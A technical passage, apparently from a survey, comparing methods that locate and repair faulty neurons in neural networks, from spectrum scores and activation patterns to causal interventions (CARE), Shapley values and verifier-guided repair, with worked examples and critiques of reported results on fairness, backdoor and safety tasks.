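They tested three networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and three on CIFAR-10. In one MNIST network, exciting ten random neurons left accuracy on the altered images at 75%, while exciting ten neurons chosen by any of the three formulas lowered it to between 20% and 23%. On one CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 20% with Tarantula and 16% with Ochiai, compared with 79% for random neurons and 90% for D*. Across the CIFAR-10 networks, D* was no better than random choice.

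Eniser and colleagues found that most of the neurons D* identified as suspicious were in the early layers of the CIFAR-10 network they examined, while Tarantula's tended to be in later ones. D*'s formula may be part of the reason. These networks misclassify 24% to 30% of test images, and D* does not separate suspicious neurons from others well when failures are common. With 300 failing and 700 passing inputs, a neuron that is active on all of them scores about 38,600. One that is active on 200 failing inputs and 100 passing ones scores only slightly higher, at 40,000.

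Averaging the gradients puts randomly chosen neurons at a disadvantage, because they may require opposite changes to the same pixel, which cancel out. In the MNIST network above, accuracy under random choice rose from 59% with one neuron to 75% with ten. This problem doesn't arise with a single neuron, and there the formulas still did better, lowering accuracy to between 16% and 26%.

The experiment therefore shows that the formulas find neurons that strongly influence the answer. Eniser and colleagues also conclude that the weights of these neurons are insufficiently trained, but this does not follow. In a classifier of cats and dogs, even a perfectly trained neuron that responds to dogs would cause a picture of a cat to be classified as a dog if something excited the neuron enough.

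### Learning what the neurons should have done

Counts over many inputs do not show what a neuron should have done on a particular failing input. *NNrepair* (Usman, Gopinath and colleagues, 2021) therefore learns how a layer normally behaves for each class. It records which neurons are on (have a positive sum) for thousands of training images. It then uses a decision tree, a model built from a chain of yes-or-no tests, to find activation patterns, which are combinations of neuron states, such as "neuron 3 on, neuron 8 off", that go with a correct answer for one class. For each class, NNrepair treats the pattern that covers the most images as the expected behavior.

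When the network misclassifies an image, NNrepair compares the layer's states with the pattern for the image's true class. Every neuron in the wrong state is suspect, which in the experiments gave between 1 and 10 neurons. Each weight leading into a suspect then gets a score:

score = average of |w_i · h_i| over failing inputs − average of |w_i · h_i| over passing inputs

This is the difference in the size of the forward impact between the two groups, whereas the 2023 version of Arachne uses the ratio. NNrepair selects the top 10% of the incoming weights and adds an unknown change δ to each. The earlier layers stay fixed, so the suspect neuron's weighted sum is linear in these changes. A constraint solver then searches for values of δ that put the neuron in the expected state on all the inputs used for the repair, both passing and failing.

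In an example from the paper, two neurons feed a suspect through weights of 2 and −1.5. On the failing input their activations are 2.5 and 2.75, so the suspect's sum is 5 − 4.125 = 0.875 and it is on, while the pattern requires it to be off. The first weight contributes 5 on the failing input and 3 on the average passing one, a score of 2. The second contributes 4.125 and about 1.31, a score of 2.81, so NNrepair changes the second. Turning the suspect off requires

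5 + (−1.5 + δ) · 2.75 ≤ 0

which holds if δ is below about −0.32. With δ = −0.4, the sum becomes −0.225 and the network classifies the input correctly, without changing its answers on the passing inputs.

Repairing the last layer needs no pattern, because the correct class determines what the output neurons must do. NNrepair treats the correct class's output neuron as the suspect and selects five of its incoming weights with the same score. The solver must make that class score highest for five failing inputs and at least five passing ones. Usman and colleagues found that using more weights or inputs often left the constraints with no solution.

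For both kinds of repair, they solve for one class at a time, which gives ten repaired networks. They then combine these by merging the weight changes or by choosing among the networks' answers. They tested the method on ordinary errors, backdoors, and adversarial images, which contain small pixel changes calculated to cause mistakes. The intermediate layer was the fully connected layer just before the output. The table gives changes in percentage points.

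| Network and type of failure | Accuracy before repair | Change, intermediate layer | Change, last layer | Change on clean images (intermediate / last) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary errors, weaker network | 96.34% | +0.20 | 0.00 | n/a |
| MNIST, ordinary errors, stronger network | 98.89% | +0.02 | 0.00 | n/a |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary errors | 81.04% | +0.03 | +0.16 | n/a |
| MNIST, backdoor | 10.38% | +1.81 | +45.56 | −0.01 / −3.11 |
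| CIFAR-10, backdoor | 15.89% | +0.81 | +3.77 | +0.02 / −0.61 |
| MNIST, adversarial images | 28.37% | +3.87 | +10.40 | −4.15 / −3.14 |

On adversarial CIFAR-10 images, the gains were only 0.34 points for the intermediate layer and 0.27 for the last. Neither layer was consistently better, but the only large gain came from the last layer, where NNrepair doesn't use activation patterns. Sun and colleagues' causality-based method later did better than NNrepair on backdoors.

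These are also the best results from several settings, which Usman and colleagues chose by accuracy on the test images. This matters most for the smallest gains (0.02 points is two images in 10,000), but it also affects the largest. For the MNIST backdoor, two ways of combining the same repaired networks raised accuracy to about 56%, while two others left it at 10.38%. The experiments include no comparison with randomly chosen neurons, so they don't show how much of any gain is due to the localization.

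Many passing images also deviate from the pattern, which is another reason to doubt that neurons in the wrong state are at fault. The patterns covered an average of between 1,013 and 2,502 of the roughly 6,000 training images in each class, and the networks classified most of those 6,000 correctly. Moving a failing image into the pattern is a reasonable way to correct it, but other combinations of neuron states would also work.

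### Comparing activations instead of states

Recording only whether a neuron is on or off discards how strongly it activates. In the *NNrepair* paper's example, one failing input produces the same on/off states as a passing input of the same class, so no neuron deviates and only a last-layer repair can correct it. A method that compares activation values can still find a difference.

BIRDNN, a method that Liang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Repairing Deep Neural Networks Based on Behavior Imitation*, designed for specifications over regions, makes this comparison. It samples failing and passing inputs from the region where the network violates the specification. If the region contains no passing inputs, it samples them from a slightly larger one. A neuron with activation h(x) on input x then gets a responsibility score:

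responsibility = Σ |h(x) − h(y)|, summed over every failing input x and every passing input y

In the three-weight example, the activations are (2, 1, 0) on the failing input and (3, 4, 2) on the passing one, so the three neurons score 1, 3 and 2. BIRDNN would select the second neuron and then the third, which the spectrum formulas and the gradient scores both miss. A repair that may change the weights leading out of these two neurons can succeed. For example, with w2 = −1.5 and w3 = 1, the failing input's score becomes 0.5 and the passing input's stays at −1. BIRDNN selects these neurons because it uses the absolute difference, which is large whether a neuron is much too quiet or much too active on failing inputs.

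Comparing every pair of inputs is slow, so Liang and colleagues also give a faster version:

responsibility = |Σ h(x) − Σ h(y)|, with one sum over the failing inputs and one over the passing inputs

The two versions can give the same neuron different scores. If a neuron's activation is 0 on half the failing inputs, 10 on the other half and 5 on every passing input, the first version gives it a high score and the second gives it zero. The faster version also uses sums where averages would be safer, so a neuron whose activation is always 1 scores 100 if there are 100 failing inputs and 200 passing ones. Neither version measures how much the neuron affects the output, and both favor neurons with generally large activations.

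Liang and colleagues tested BIRDNN on three ACAS Xu networks, including the one that violates the eighth property. They used 10,000 failing and 10,000 passing samples and let BIRDNN change the weights of ten neurons. It corrected all the failing test samples on all three networks with no loss of accuracy on the passing ones. The method of Sun and colleagues corrected between 99.35% and 100% of the failing samples, but it was slower. It took 36 to 41 seconds to locate the neurons and 198 to 370 seconds for the whole repair, while BIRDNN took less than a tenth of a second and about 17 seconds. BIRDNN's short localization time suggests that this was its faster version, since comparing every failing sample with every passing one would involve 100 million pairs.

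This is strong evidence that the score takes little compute and is good enough to correct sampled failures in these networks, but weaker evidence that it finds the neurons responsible. Liang and colleagues did not try random neurons. When they restricted the repair to one layer of the network that violates the eighth property, it corrected at least 99.96% of the failing samples whichever layer they chose, so this network is not a demanding test of localization. Five neurons were enough in every layer, while one or three failed in some.

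### Paths through the network

A neuron affects the answer only through the neurons after it, so *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee, 2023) looks for suspicious paths. Layer-wise relevance propagation first divides the predicted class's score among the neurons of the last hidden layer in proportion to their contributions. It then divides each neuron's share among the neurons in the layer before, and repeats this back to the input. The critical neurons in each layer are the smallest set that together hold more than 70% of the score. The method computes spectrum scores for critical neurons and links the most suspicious ones in successive layers into a path.

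Like DeepFault, it generates failing inputs and does not repair the network. It can raise all the suspicious activations at once or in stages, layer by layer, while keeping the earlier layers active. Hashemifar and colleagues report a fault detection rate of 96.75% for the staged version, compared with 89.90% for DeepFault. The rate is roughly the share of misclassified generated images that activate the suspicious neurons. The two figures use different formulas, Tarantula for the path method and Ochiai for DeepFault. Averaging the paper's results over six networks and three numbers of neurons for each formula gives a less favorable picture:

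| Formula | DeepFault | Paths, all at once | Paths, in stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarantula | 34% | 67% | 97% |
| Ochiai | 90% | 61% | 61% |

With Ochiai, DeepFault is well ahead of the path method. With Tarantula, the path method leads, but much of its lead comes from generating images in stages, which doesn't change which neurons are chosen. The measure is also somewhat circular, since images score higher for activating the same neurons that the generator targets. Hashemifar and colleagues found that Tarantula and Ochiai flag largely different neurons, particularly in convolutional networks (the usual kind for images), so the choice of formula can matter as much as the choice between neurons and paths.

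### Thresholds, class mix and cause

The threshold can also change the ranking. Neuron C in the invented table is active on every input when the threshold is zero. If its activation exceeds 2 on 15 of the 20 failing inputs and 10 of the 100 passing ones, raising the threshold to 2 increases its Tarantula score from 0.50 to 0.88. Zero is a natural threshold for ReLU, and Hashemifar and colleagues use it. Eniser and colleagues do not state their threshold, and their networks use leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative sums by 0.01 instead of setting them to zero.

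Smooth activation functions have no natural cutoff between active and inactive neurons. Sigmoid outputs lie between 0 and 1, so a threshold of zero would count every neuron as active. With tanh, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1, the same threshold would count a neuron at −0.9 as inactive even though it affects the next layer as strongly as one at 0.9. Usman and colleagues suggest that their patterns could use a threshold for such functions, but they tested only ReLU layers. Scores based on the activation values need no threshold. Liang and colleagues replaced ReLU in one ACAS Xu network with tanh and with ELU, which is curved below zero, and BIRDNN still repaired both versions almost completely. The neuron score that Ishimoto and colleagues use in RepTran also works without a threshold.

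A more basic difficulty is that failing and passing inputs differ in ways unrelated to the fault. Suppose a classifier sees 100 images from each of ten classes and fails on 50, of which 40 are cats. A neuron active on every cat and nothing else is active on 40 of the 50 failing images and 60 of the 950 passing ones, which gives it a Tarantula score of 0.93. Yet it responds to all cats alike, including the 60 that the network classifies correctly. If the comparison includes only cats, its score drops to 0.5. DeepFault avoids this problem by analyzing each class separately. NNrepair compares states within a class, but in the paper's example the passing inputs used to score the weights come from both classes.

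Comparing passing and failing inputs within one class still does not separate cause from effect. The output depends only on the activations in the last hidden layer, so those activations must differ between a cat that the network classifies correctly and one that it classifies as a dog, even if the error began several layers earlier. Most of the suspicious neurons that DeepFault found in the MNIST networks were in the deeper layers, which its tie-breaking rule also favors. A neuron there may only be passing on an error from an earlier layer. To find out whether it is the cause, one has to change its activation and see whether the failure goes away.

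## How is a neuron's causal contribution to a failure measured?

A repair method can test whether a neuron causes a failure by intervening on it. The method holds the neuron's activation at a chosen value, lets the rest of the network respond to many inputs, and measures how badly the network fails. Sun and colleagues built their method, CARE (causality-based repair), around this test. Other methods extend the test from single neurons to groups.

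### Observing and intervening

In causal inference, the do-operator marks an intervention. E[y | x = 0] is the average of y over the cases in which x happens to be zero, while E[y | do(x = 0)] is the average of y when someone sets x to zero in every case. Sun and colleagues use the example of a medicine. Young people may not need it and often recover faster anyway, so patients who take it may recover more slowly than those who don't, even if it helps. Deciding at random who takes the medicine would remove the influence of age.

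In a network, the input can create the same kind of misleading correlation. Suppose two neurons are active on every picture of a cat, but only one feeds the "cat" score. When the other neuron is silent, the score is usually low because none of those pictures show cats. But silencing that neuron would not change the score. A formula that counts activations rates the two neurons equally, so an intervention is needed to show which one affects the score.

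Sun and colleagues make this exact by treating the network as a structural causal model, which consists of variables, a function that computes each variable from its direct causes, and outside factors that the model does not explain. Here the variables are the neurons, and each neuron's direct causes are the neurons in the layer before it. Its function is the weighted sum followed by the activation function. The intervention do(h = β) replaces that function with the constant β. Earlier neurons keep their values, and the values of later ones are recomputed. Researchers in medicine have to estimate such functions from data, but a network's functions are fully known, so anyone with access to the weights can carry out the intervention exactly.

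### CARE's score

For a treatment that a patient either receives or doesn't, the usual measure is the average causal effect:

ACE = E[y | do(x = 1)] − E[y | do(x = 0)]

An activation can take any value in a range, so CARE uses only one term, which Sun and colleagues call the causal attribution of neuron x:

causal attribution = E[y | do(x = β)]

Here y measures the network's misbehavior, and the average is over the input distribution. Subtracting the unmodified network's misbehavior would not change the ranking, because it is the same for every neuron.

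The definition of y depends on the requirement. Write N_t(u) for the network's score for output t on input u.

- **Unfairness:** y = |N_t(u) − N_t(u′)|, where t is the favorable outcome and u and u′ describe two people who differ only in a protected attribute such as gender.
- **Backdoors:** y = N_t(u), where t is the class that the attacker wants. The inputs can be clean or carry the trigger.
- **Safety violations:** y = N_t(u), where t is the desired output.

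The definition for safety fits ACAS Xu, which chooses the output with the lowest score. Networks normally choose the output with the highest score, and for those the definition would need the opposite sign.

The definition for unfairness doesn't quite match the specification, which limits the gap between men's and women's rates of favorable predictions. A network can treat people who differ only in gender alike and still favor men, if it relies on a feature that differs between the groups, such as working hours. Sun and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments by sampling each input feature independently, but features in real data can't be assumed to be independent.

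The procedure has four steps:

1. Sample inputs according to their distribution.
2. Hold one hidden neuron at β, run the network on the samples and average y.
3. Do the same for every other hidden neuron.
4. Rank the neurons by their averages and keep the top 10%.

Particle swarm optimization, a search method, then adjusts the weights of the selected neurons. For the network that predicts income from census data, CARE scored all the neurons in two minutes, half of the total repair time, using 12,400 samples. A few neurons stood out, including one in the third hidden layer and one in the fifth, and CARE selected 13 to repair. The repair narrowed the gap between men and women from 1.30 to 0.70 percentage points, and accuracy fell from 88% to 86%.

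The number of tests grows in proportion to the number of neurons, and each test takes longer in a larger network. Doubling the width of every layer doubles the neurons and roughly quadruples the weights, so the procedure takes about eight times as much computation. In convolutional networks, Sun and colleagues save time by applying CARE only to the fully connected layers, but localization can still be slow. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, measured CARE's localization at 43 seconds on a network for small CIFAR-10 pictures and nine and a half hours on a larger one for full-size photographs.

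### What the forced value changes

In the three-weight example, s = h1 − 3·h2 + 4·h3 is −1 on both the failing input (2, 1, 0) and the passing input (3, 4, 2). It should be positive on the failing input. The table gives the scores when one neuron is held at 0 or 3.

| Neuron held | Failing input, held at 0 | Passing input, held at 0 | Failing input, held at 3 | Passing input, held at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
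| First | −3 | −4 | 0 | −1 |
| Second | 2 | 11 | −7 | 2 |
| Third | −1 | −9 | 11 | 3 |

Forcing the second neuron to zero corrects the failing input (s = 2), so this neuron causes the failure. Forcing it to zero also breaks the passing input (s = 11). CARE's score doesn't reflect this damage because y measures only the misbehavior. CARE accounts for accuracy later, when it searches for new weights.

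The choice of β can change which neuron is selected. Let y be −s on the failing input, so that a higher y means a worse failure. When β is 3, the second neuron has the highest y, so a method that keeps the highest-scoring neurons selects it. When β is 0, the second neuron has the lowest y, because silencing it removes the failure, and the same method selects the first neuron instead. Sun and colleagues define the score for any β but give no rule for choosing one.

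Holding neurons at nonzero values can also reveal the influence of those that are inactive on the failing input. Holding the third neuron at 3 raises s to 11.

For neurons in the last hidden layer, an intervention adds little information to the simpler scores. Holding such a neuron at β changes s by w · (β − h), where w is the gradient of s with respect to the activation and β − h is the change in activation. With β = 0, this is the forward impact with its sign reversed. Interventions give different results from the simpler scores in earlier layers, where a change passes through other ReLUs, and for large changes that switch neurons on or off.

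### Causal, gradient, random and no selection

Sun and colleagues compared four ways of choosing what to change on 12 repair tasks. CARE, gradient-based selection and random selection each chose the same number of neurons, while the fourth option let the search change every weight. Six tasks concerned fairness in networks that predict income, credit risk or the response to a bank's marketing, three concerned backdoors in image classifiers, and three concerned safety properties of ACAS Xu networks. The comparison does not test Arachne, because gradient-based selection here used the gradient of the output with respect to a neuron's activation, whereas Arachne scores individual weights by the gradient of the loss.

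The averages below come from the paper's results for each task. Each cell shows the share of the misbehavior that the repair removed, followed by the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Tasks | CARE | Gradient | Random | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness (6) | 61.9%, −1.5 | 73.6%, −17.8 | 73.7%, −11.8 | 67.8%, −20.1 |
| Backdoors (3) | 99.5%, +0.1 | 27.4%, −0.2 | 6.4%, −2.3 | 36.2%, −0.4 |
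| Safety (3) | 99.8%, 0.0 | 35.7%, 0.0 | 24.4%, 0.0 | 74.2%, 0.0 |
| All 12 | 80.8%, −0.7 | 52.6%, −9.0 | 44.5%, −6.5 | 61.5%, −10.2 |

(The paper's text gives 47.6% for random selection. That figure appears to come from dividing the total for the three safety tasks by two.)

The results for backdoors and safety strongly favor causal selection. On the ACAS Xu network that violates the eighth property, CARE corrected 99.4% of the violations, while random selection corrected 2.1% and gradient-based selection almost none. Liang and colleagues found that BIRDNN could repair this network in any layer, so the choice of neurons within a layer may matter more here than the choice of layer. But CARE and BIRDNN also search differently, which could explain part of the contrast.

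On fairness, CARE removed less of the misbehavior than even random selection did, but it preserved more accuracy. On the census network, gradient-based selection removed more of the gap than CARE for all three protected attributes (for race, 99.5% compared with 72.2%). But it lowered accuracy by 12 to 18 points, while CARE lowered it by 2 or 3. About three quarters of the people in the census data earn $50,000 or less, so a network that predicted a low income for everyone would be perfectly fair and about 76% accurate, but useless. The gradient-based repair for race left the network 76% accurate, which suggests that the network had come close to doing this.

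Two features of the comparison may favor CARE. Sun and colleagues set the balance between misbehavior and accuracy separately for each task, after studying how it affected CARE, and used the same settings for the other selections. They also gave the search over all weights only as much time as CARE took, which was too short for it to converge. The last column therefore shows that localization helps when time is short, but not how a longer search over all the weights would have ended.

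A ranking of the neurons that cause unfairness can also leave out neurons that counteract it. *Information-Theoretic Testing and Debugging of Fairness Defects in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes DICE, a tool that switches neurons on or off and measures how the amount of discrimination changes. Neurons that reduce discrimination when active had an average effect of 4% to 55%, compared with 0.6% to 18.3% for neurons that increase it. DICE repairs a network by activating the helpful neurons or deactivating the harmful ones.

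### When neurons act together

CARE tests one neuron at a time, so it can miss a failure that several neurons produce together. Suppose two neurons with activations a and b determine how strongly a network fails:

f = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b)

Both activations are 1 on the failing input, which gives f = 1. Silencing either neuron alone leaves f at 1, because the other is enough to cause the failure. Each neuron therefore looks harmless, although silencing both would reduce f to 0. The gradient with respect to each activation is also zero, because 1 − a − b is −1 and ReLU is flat there. If a failure needs both neurons, silencing them one at a time instead overstates each neuron's contribution, because silencing either one removes the failure and each gets full credit for it.

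Measuring how often such joint effects make a localization score fail requires networks whose faulty neurons are known. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BDefects4NN*, created 1,654 such networks by planting backdoors in chosen groups of neurons. They then tested six scores by how well the neurons each one selected overlapped with the backdoored neurons.

One of the six, SLICER, measures how much each neuron contributes to the output on clean images and flags those that contribute least. On CIFAR-10 its overlap averaged 12.5%, where 100% is a perfect match. Ignoring the extra weight that the measure gives to influential neurons, this means finding about one planted neuron in five. The best score, which uses only the weights, averaged 41.8%, falling from 82% for the smallest planted groups to 19% for the largest. SLICER's poor result doesn't carry over directly to CARE, which selects neurons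 that affect the failure rather than those that contribute little on clean images. But it does show that scoring neurons separately can miss most of a group whose members are known to work together.

Xiao and colleagues also silenced whole groups of neurons. Silencing the planted neurons lowered the backdoor's success rate by 89% on average and accuracy on clean images by 10%. Silencing all the other neurons, more than 80% of the network, also suppressed the backdoor, by 71% on average for three attacks on traffic-sign classifiers. But these networks could then hardly recognize any image, with or without the trigger. If silencing neurons removes a failure, that is therefore only weak evidence that they caused it, unless the network still answers correctly where it did before.

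CARE partly avoids the problem of joint effects because its search adjusts the weights of all the listed neurons together, so the list only has to contain enough useful ones. This works when each neuron has some effect of its own, but two neurons that can fully replace each other may both be missing from the list. In *Causality-Driven Neural Network Repair*, a short survey of causal methods, Vares and Johnson (2025) describe a newer method, CCBR, which traces counterfactuals, meaning what the network would have done on an input if a neuron had behaved differently. They list the computation it requires and some loss of accuracy as drawbacks, and consider its use on larger networks uncertain.

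### Sharing the blame with Shapley values

Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, divide a joint result among the members of a group. Applied to a network, the method starts with all neurons switched off, or set to reference values, and switches them on one by one in some order. A neuron's contribution is the change in the failure when its turn comes. Its Shapley value is the average of this change over all possible orders:

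φ_i = average of [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here S is the set of neurons that come before neuron i in the order, and v(S) is the size of the failure when only the neurons in S are on. In the example with a and b, whichever neuron comes first raises f from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5. The values always add up to the total effect, which is 1 in this example.

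Exact Shapley values are impractical to compute for real networks because the number of sets doubles with every added neuron. Even the census network, with 139 neurons, has about 7 × 10⁴¹ sets. *Neuron Shapley* (2020) estimates the values for image classifiers, treating each filter as a neuron. A filter is a small grid of weights that a convolutional network slides across the image. To make a network fairer, the method sets the filters with the most negative contributions to zero, which needs neither retraining nor a large training set. In a test with adversarial images, removing 16 filters chosen by this method gave the same protection as removing 20 chosen by conductance, a gradient-based score.

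SHARPEN, the method of Sun, Chen and colleagues, uses Deep SHAP, a much faster approximation that computes all the contributions in a single backward pass. For each activation function, Deep SHAP compares the value on the failing input with a reference value and draws a straight line between the two. In the example, if both neurons output 0 on the reference input, the sum 1 − a − b falls from 1 on that input to −1 on the failing one, and its ReLU falls from 1 to 0. Deep SHAP therefore counts each unit of change in the sum as half a unit of change in the output, which gives each neuron a contribution of 0.5. This matches the exact value, whereas the ordinary gradient is zero at the failing input and gives neither neuron any contribution. In networks with many layers, Deep SHAP can differ from the exact value because it replaces every bend with a straight line.

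For a backdoor, SHARPEN compares the faulty network with a clean version of it on the same triggered input. It first scores whole layers, then single neurons within the most suspicious layers:

layer score = average of |φ_faulty − φ_clean| over the layer's activations

neuron score = |φ_faulty − φ_clean|

In one classifier, the last two fully connected layers had the highest scores, which fits CARE's practice of examining only fully connected layers, but SHARPEN also selected two convolutional layers. If a suspicious activation belongs to a convolutional layer, SHARPEN traces it to the filter that produced it and to the weights in that filter with the largest forward impact. It then uses a search algorithm called CMA-ES to change the selected weights.

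Sun, Chen and colleagues tested SHARPEN on three networks, with three kinds of backdoor trigger for each. The table gives average percentage changes and the time each method took to localize faults.

| Network | CARE: backdoor success, accuracy | SHARPEN: backdoor success, accuracy | Localization time (CARE / SHARPEN) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13, CIFAR-10 | −97.9%, −5.8% | −98.7%, −1.0% | 43 s / 8 s |
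| ResNet18, traffic signs | −94.4%, −4.3% | −100.0%, +4.7% | 46 s / 4 s |
| VGG16, ten ImageNet classes | −0.8%, −2.2% | −91.9%, −5.3% | 34,324 s / 12 s |

On fairness tasks, SHARPEN reduced unfairness by 78% on average, and CARE by less than half. SHARPEN's search also differs from CARE's, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of localization. A direct test kept SHARPEN's search but replaced its selected neurons with random or lowest-ranked ones. On VGG13, repairing the selected neurons reduced a backdoor's success by 99%, while repairing either substitute set reduced it by less than 1%. For racial bias in the census network, repairing the selected neurons reduced unfairness by 91%, compared with 36% for random neurons and 17% for the lowest-ranked ones. Random selection again worked much better in a small network with a fairness problem than in a large one with a backdoor.

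The need for a clean network limits the practical value of the backdoor results. In the experiments, the clean version was the same network before the attack, but someone who has that version can use it instead. The comparison also finds every neuron whose role has changed, including those that have lost a useful function. One high-scoring convolutional channel responded strongly to the main object in the clean network but only weakly in the attacked one, which doesn't show that the channel drives the backdoor.

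### Freezing the neurons

IDNN, a method from 2024, looks for the smallest set of neurons that removes the failure when their outputs are frozen at fixed values. It then leaves them frozen as the repair, so it doesn't need a second search for new weights. Because it measures the effect of a whole set, it can detect neurons that matter only together, provided that its search considers them together. In the fairness experiments of Sun, Chen and colleagues, IDNN reduced unfairness by 68% on average, second only to SHARPEN, but it reduced accuracy by 4.0%, compared with 1.8% for SHARPEN.

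*AtPatch* (Weng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested CARE and IDNN on transformers, which the tests in the SHARPEN and CARE papers had not included. It used image classifiers for nine backdoor tasks and tabular-data networks for seven fairness tasks. The table gives averages. Unfairness is the share of predictions that change when only a protected attribute changes.

| Measure | Before repair | CARE | IDNN |
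|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor success rate | 98.8% | 7.6% | 9.5% |
| Accuracy of the image classifiers | 88.9% | 68.6% | 73.1% |
| Unfairness | 9.9% | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| Accuracy of the tabular networks | 79.2% | 77.4% | 77.7% |

Both methods worked reasonably well on fairness. They also suppressed most of the backdoors, but many of the repaired classifiers lost so much accuracy that they would be useless. In the worst case, CARE reduced a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 82% to 27%. In some settings IDNN froze 80% of the neurons, and backdoors on CIFAR-10 still often worked. IDNN took 21 minutes on average to find the neurons, and more than three hours on one large CIFAR-10 model, because it analyzes the contribution of every neuron.

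Weng and colleagues blame attention, the mechanism by which a transformer decides, separately for each input, how much each part of the input influences the others. A neuron's role may therefore change from one input to the next, so a fixed edit may suit only some inputs. As support, they took 100 images whose trigger had fooled a transformer and removed the attention to the parts of the image that contained the trigger. Only 3 of the images still fooled the network. When they removed the attention to any other part instead, an average of 99.3 images still fooled it. This is very clear causal evidence, and it suggests that in some transformers the neuron may be the wrong unit to test. Weng and colleagues were promoting a rival method that corrects attention while the network runs, but the accuracy losses in their comparison are too large to dismiss for that reason.

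### Activations that never occur in use

An intervention can also put a network into a state that no real input produces. In the three-weight example, forcing the second neuron to zero on the passing input gives activations of (3, 0, 2) and a score of 11. If the first and third neurons are never active without the second, this combination never occurs in normal use, and the score of 11 is weak evidence of how the network normally behaves. The risk is greatest when β lies outside the neuron's usual range, but it remains when β is an ordinary value, because related neurons normally change together.

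Choosing β from the values a neuron takes on passing inputs reduces the problem. Deep SHAP similarly takes its reference activations from ordinary inputs. Weng and colleagues' method replaces abnormal attention with the average attention on clean data, which is a less crude substitute than zero. These choices don't guarantee that the neurons' values fit together.

A repair method can also tolerate some unrealistic tests, because it uses them only to decide where to search. CARE checks the repaired network against the specification and measures its accuracy again, so a misleading score is more likely to cause a failed search than to hide a bad repair. The objection is much weaker for IDNN, because the frozen values stay in place when the network goes back into use. Any unusual state they create becomes the network's normal state, and engineers can test it directly on passing and failing inputs.

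## What can a formal verifier add to the search for responsible neurons?

The scores in the previous sections come from particular inputs, so they can only reflect failures that someone has already found. A verifier analyzes every input in a region at once. Repair methods use it to find failures that sampling missed, or to score neurons by their effect across the region. Some also use it to check the repaired network, and only this check gives a guarantee.

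### What a verifier returns

A verifier may prove a property, find an input that violates it (a counterexample), run out of time, or return "unknown", as Dong, Wang and colleagues (2020) explain in *Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly*.

Complete verifiers always find a proof or a counterexample if they have enough time. However, the problem is NP-hard, and *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) puts their practical limit at hundreds of neurons. Incomplete verifiers can handle about 100,000 neurons because they only compute bounds on the network's output. If even the worst output within the bounds meets the property, the property holds. If not, the network may still satisfy it, because the bounds are usually wider than the true range.

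Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a network that has two inputs and two hidden neurons:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + 6·x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − 6·x2)

y = 1 − 0.1·h1 − 0.1·h2

The first input, x1, is a protected attribute that ranges from 0 to 8. The second, x2, is an ordinary attribute on which similar people may differ by up to 1. The prediction is positive if y is at least 0. For a person with x1 = 4 and x2 = 0, y is 0.2, so the prediction is positive. Fairness requires the same prediction for everyone whose x2 is within 1 of this person's, whatever their x1, so y must not fall below 0 anywhere in this region. But at x1 = 8 and x2 = 1, the activations are 14 and 2, and y is −0.6.

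The simplest way to bound y is interval bound propagation, which tracks the range of each neuron separately. Both hidden sums lie between −6 and 14, so both activations lie between 0 and 14, and y is at least 1 − 1.4 − 1.4 = −1.8. This bound is too pessimistic because h1 reaches 14 only when x2 = 1 and h2 only when x2 = −1, so they cannot both be 14 for the same input.

Linear relaxation keeps track of such connections by bounding each ReLU between two straight lines. If a neuron's sum z lies between l and u, with l below 0 and u above it, then:

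k·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l) / (u − l), for any k from 0 to 1

For the first neuron, l = −6 and u = 14, so h1 is at most 0.7·(x1 + 6·x2 + 6). Similarly, h2 is at most 0.7·(x1 − 6·x2 + 6). Adding the two bounds cancels x2, so h1 + h2 is at most 1.4·x1 + 8.4. This is at most 19.6, so y is at least −0.96, while its true minimum is −0.6.

The remaining error can prevent the verifier from proving that a correct region is correct. In the half of the region where x1 is at most 4, y never falls below 0, but linear relaxation gives a lower bound of −0.25, so the verifier would return "unknown". Splitting the region into smaller parts narrows the neurons' ranges and tightens the bounds, but requires more verification runs.

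### How samples can miss a neuron

Suppose the network's only known failure is at x1 = 8 and x2 = 1. The first neuron subtracts 1.4 from y there and the second subtracts 0.2, so both gradient and forward impact single out the weight leading out of the first neuron. Halving that weight to −0.05 raises y to 0.1, which corrects the failure. But at x1 = 8 and x2 = −1, the two activations swap, and y is still −0.5 even after this change. The second neuron matters just as much as the first, but in a part of the region that the sample doesn't cover.

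A few more samples would reveal the problem here, since the network fails in more than a third of the region. Extra samples are less likely to reveal a problem when violations are rare or the region has many dimensions. Ma, Xuan and colleagues make this objection to earlier fairness repairs, which compare pairs of similar people. A finite set of pairs can't cover everyone who counts as similar, so the repaired network may still give very different outputs for similar people who weren't sampled.

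### Verify, change a neuron, verify again

Dong and colleagues built a repair loop around a verifier called DeepPoly, which uses linear relaxation. The loop works as follows:

1. Run the verifier on the region. If it proves the property, leave the network unchanged there.
2. If it doesn't, split the region in two and verify each part separately. Continue until the parts pass or the verifier's input format allows no further splits.
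3. For each part that still fails, use a solver to find a counterexample and compute a loss that measures how badly the network violates the property on it.
4. Compute the gradient of this loss with respect to every neuron's output, and select the neuron with the largest gradient.
5. Move that neuron's output a step against its gradient and hold it at the new value throughout this part of the region.
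6. Check the counterexample, then run the verifier again. If the property still isn't proved, go back to step 4.

The loop stops once it has changed 5% of the neurons, and it can't change any neuron more than 50 times. If the property requires that "clear of conflict" not have the highest score, the loss is the probability of that advisory when the network's scores are converted to probabilities.

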